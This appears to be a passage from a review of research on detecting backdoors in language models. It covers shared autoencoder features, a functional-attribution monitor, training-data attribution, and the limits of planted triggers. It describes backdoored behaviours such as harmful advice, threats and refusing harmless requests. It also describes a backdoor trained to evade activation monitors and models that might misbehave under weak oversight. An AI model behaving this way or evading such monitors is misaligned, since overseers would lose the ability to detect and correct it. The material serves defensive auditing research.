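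To approximate an audit with an unknown trigger, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. In layer 15, steering with features from these autoencoders produced French 91% of the time and German 93%. But the autoencoders disrupted the backdoor too much for a valid ablation test, so it is unclear whether the trigger acts through these features or they just control the output language in general. The researchers also selected the features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They tried a 24-billion-parameter model too, but training the autoencoders was unreliable at that size.

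### A mechanism shared by different backdoors

If different backdoors used the same features, an auditor who does not know a suspect model's trigger could learn those features from known backdoors and then look for them in the model. Mahmoud and colleagues claim to have found such a shared mechanism.

They run a backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, its average shift over $N$ prompts is

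$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(z_{\text{backdoored},i}^{(j)} - z_{\text{clean},i}^{(j)}\big)$$

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten features with the largest shifts. Five features appeared in at least two of the lists. The researchers then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors. The table gives the reduction in attack success for three of the five features.

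| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Used to find the features* | | | |
| Answers harmful requests | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Writes a fixed threatening message | 100% | 97% | 8% |
| Refuses to help without a password | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Not used to find the features* | | | |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| Gives harmful advice to users in one country | 14% | 81% | 79% |
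| Mislabels sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22% | 5% | 42% |

The password backdoor works in reverse (its trigger restores normal help), so suppression should have little effect on it. For each of the other backdoors, at least one feature had a clear effect, but no feature worked well on all of them. This supports a small set of overlapping features better than a single feature that controls every backdoor. The effect was weakest for the backdoor planted by editing weights.

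The overlap is far greater than chance. Three random lists of ten from about 65,000 features would share 0.005 features on average. But some features might shift after almost any fine-tuning, whether or not it plants a backdoor. A comparison with models fine-tuned on harmless data would help rule this out.

Amplifying the features can bring out the behaviour without the trigger, which is the most useful result for an audit. Amplifying feature 3459 produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts and harmful advice on 78%. An auditor could do this without knowing the trigger or the bad output, then read what the model writes. The same amplification in a clean model would serve as a control, because strong amplification might produce bad answers in any model. The method could miss a backdoor, since amplifying feature 3459 produced the threatening message and the unwarranted refusals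 only 1% of the time.

The features are less reliable as detectors. On average, the best single feature separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, but a defender would have to know which feature to use. A classifier trained on the harmful-request backdoor and applied unchanged to the other backdoors reached 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B but only 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B, where one of the generic probes scored 0.59.

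### Comparing an answer with trusted examples

A monitor can also check for a hidden behaviour without reading features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples.

They make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small changes to its weights, and record how each copy's loss changes on every input. If two answers rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input $x$ with the model's own answer $\hat{y}$, the score is the average correlation with a trusted set $D$:

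$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x,\hat{y};w)\big)$$

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four altered copies. A clean input with losses of 2, 4, 5 and 7 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered input with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example doesn't account for the answer.

A triggered input should score low because a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely on weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. In practice, backdoors are not fully separate from the model's ordinary processing. For example, Gaperon's triggers work through the same components that the model uses for ordinary French, though the part that recognises the trigger may still be separate enough to lower the correlation.

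Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Each row shows the AUROC at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
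| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The software engineer backdoor is the more demanding test of a semantic trigger, because the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. Functional attribution lost almost no accuracy on it. The backdoor in the last row was deliberately trained to be harder to detect from activations, which functional attribution doesn't use.

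These figures count only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so they don't include triggered inputs that failed to activate the backdoor. A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean inputs and one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a million requests produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 100 real detections. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based monitor first and using their functional attribution method only on the inputs it flags, partly because attribution takes much more computation per input.

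The method also needs a set of examples for which the defender trusts that the model is using normal mechanisms, not just that the answers are correct. It still worked when up to 5% of these examples contained the trigger. But like a probe, it can't examine a backdoor until someone supplies a triggered input.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Once a developer has seen a bad answer, attribution can point to the training examples behind it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, do this by comparing activations and gradients. For each example $z$, they join the activation at the last token of the prompt, $H_{\text{last}}$, to the gradient at the first token of the response, $g_{\text{first}}$. The first part describes what the model has read, and the second how its activations should change to produce the response. The influence score is the cosine similarity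 of two such vectors:

$$h(z) = [\,H_{\text{last}}(z),\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\,], \qquad I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(h(z_{\text{train}}),\,h(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a two-letter trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Between 99.9% and 100% of the 100 highest-scoring training examples were poisoned. Random selection would give 5%, and the six older methods mostly did little better.

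The score measures similarity, so a high score doesn't prove that an example caused the answer. All the poisoned examples shared a trigger and a type of response with the test input, which probably made them easy to find. To establish cause, a developer would have to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

The method also requires the training data, which an outside auditor rarely has, and even the developer may have too much data to process. In a related test on harmful examples, processing about 5,000 examples with the 7-billion-parameter Llama took 0.37 hours. At that rate, a billion examples of similar length would take about 74,000 hours, although a developer could divide the work among many machines. The method scaled to a 70-billion-parameter model, where 98.5% of the top 100 examples were harmful, but that test used the same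 small fine-tuning set.

### Planted backdoors as a test of auditing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted. Lyons Keenan and colleagues defend this approach because nobody can reliably obtain models that have learned to deceive on their own. A planted backdoor is repeatable, and the researcher knows what the auditor should find. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, researchers cannot tell whether the method failed or the model had no hidden behaviour.

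Qin and colleagues object to using arbitrary strings as triggers because a string at the end of a prompt resembles an outside attack. They think a model's own bad behaviour would more likely depend on a condition it can detect, such as weak oversight. They also regard their success on toy models as weak evidence, because training a model to give one fixed response may produce an unusually simple mechanism.

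The detection results support the objection to string triggers. On Gemma 2 2B, the four activation-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97 when the trigger was a fixed tag, but 0.45 to 0.76 when it was the user's occupation. Microsoft's scanner caught most backdoors with a fixed trigger and output but missed every model that responded to a task. Good results on string triggers are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch even other planted backdoors.

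Behaviours that arise in training may not always be harder to find. Qin and colleagues point out that a model has to compute whether a condition such as weak oversight holds, which may leave intermediate features for an auditor to discover. Their method also failed to connect two moons with Mars, although nobody had tried to hide the connection, so at least part of the failure in realistic settings comes from the method.

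Hidden behaviours with no separate mechanism could be the hardest to detect. A model that favours some job applicants might do so through the same features it uses for ordinary judgements about experience and skill. Trusted examples would then account for the biased decision, and functional attribution would give it a normal score. Experiments on backdoors with a fixed response can't test for this problem, because the model would almost never write that response otherwise.
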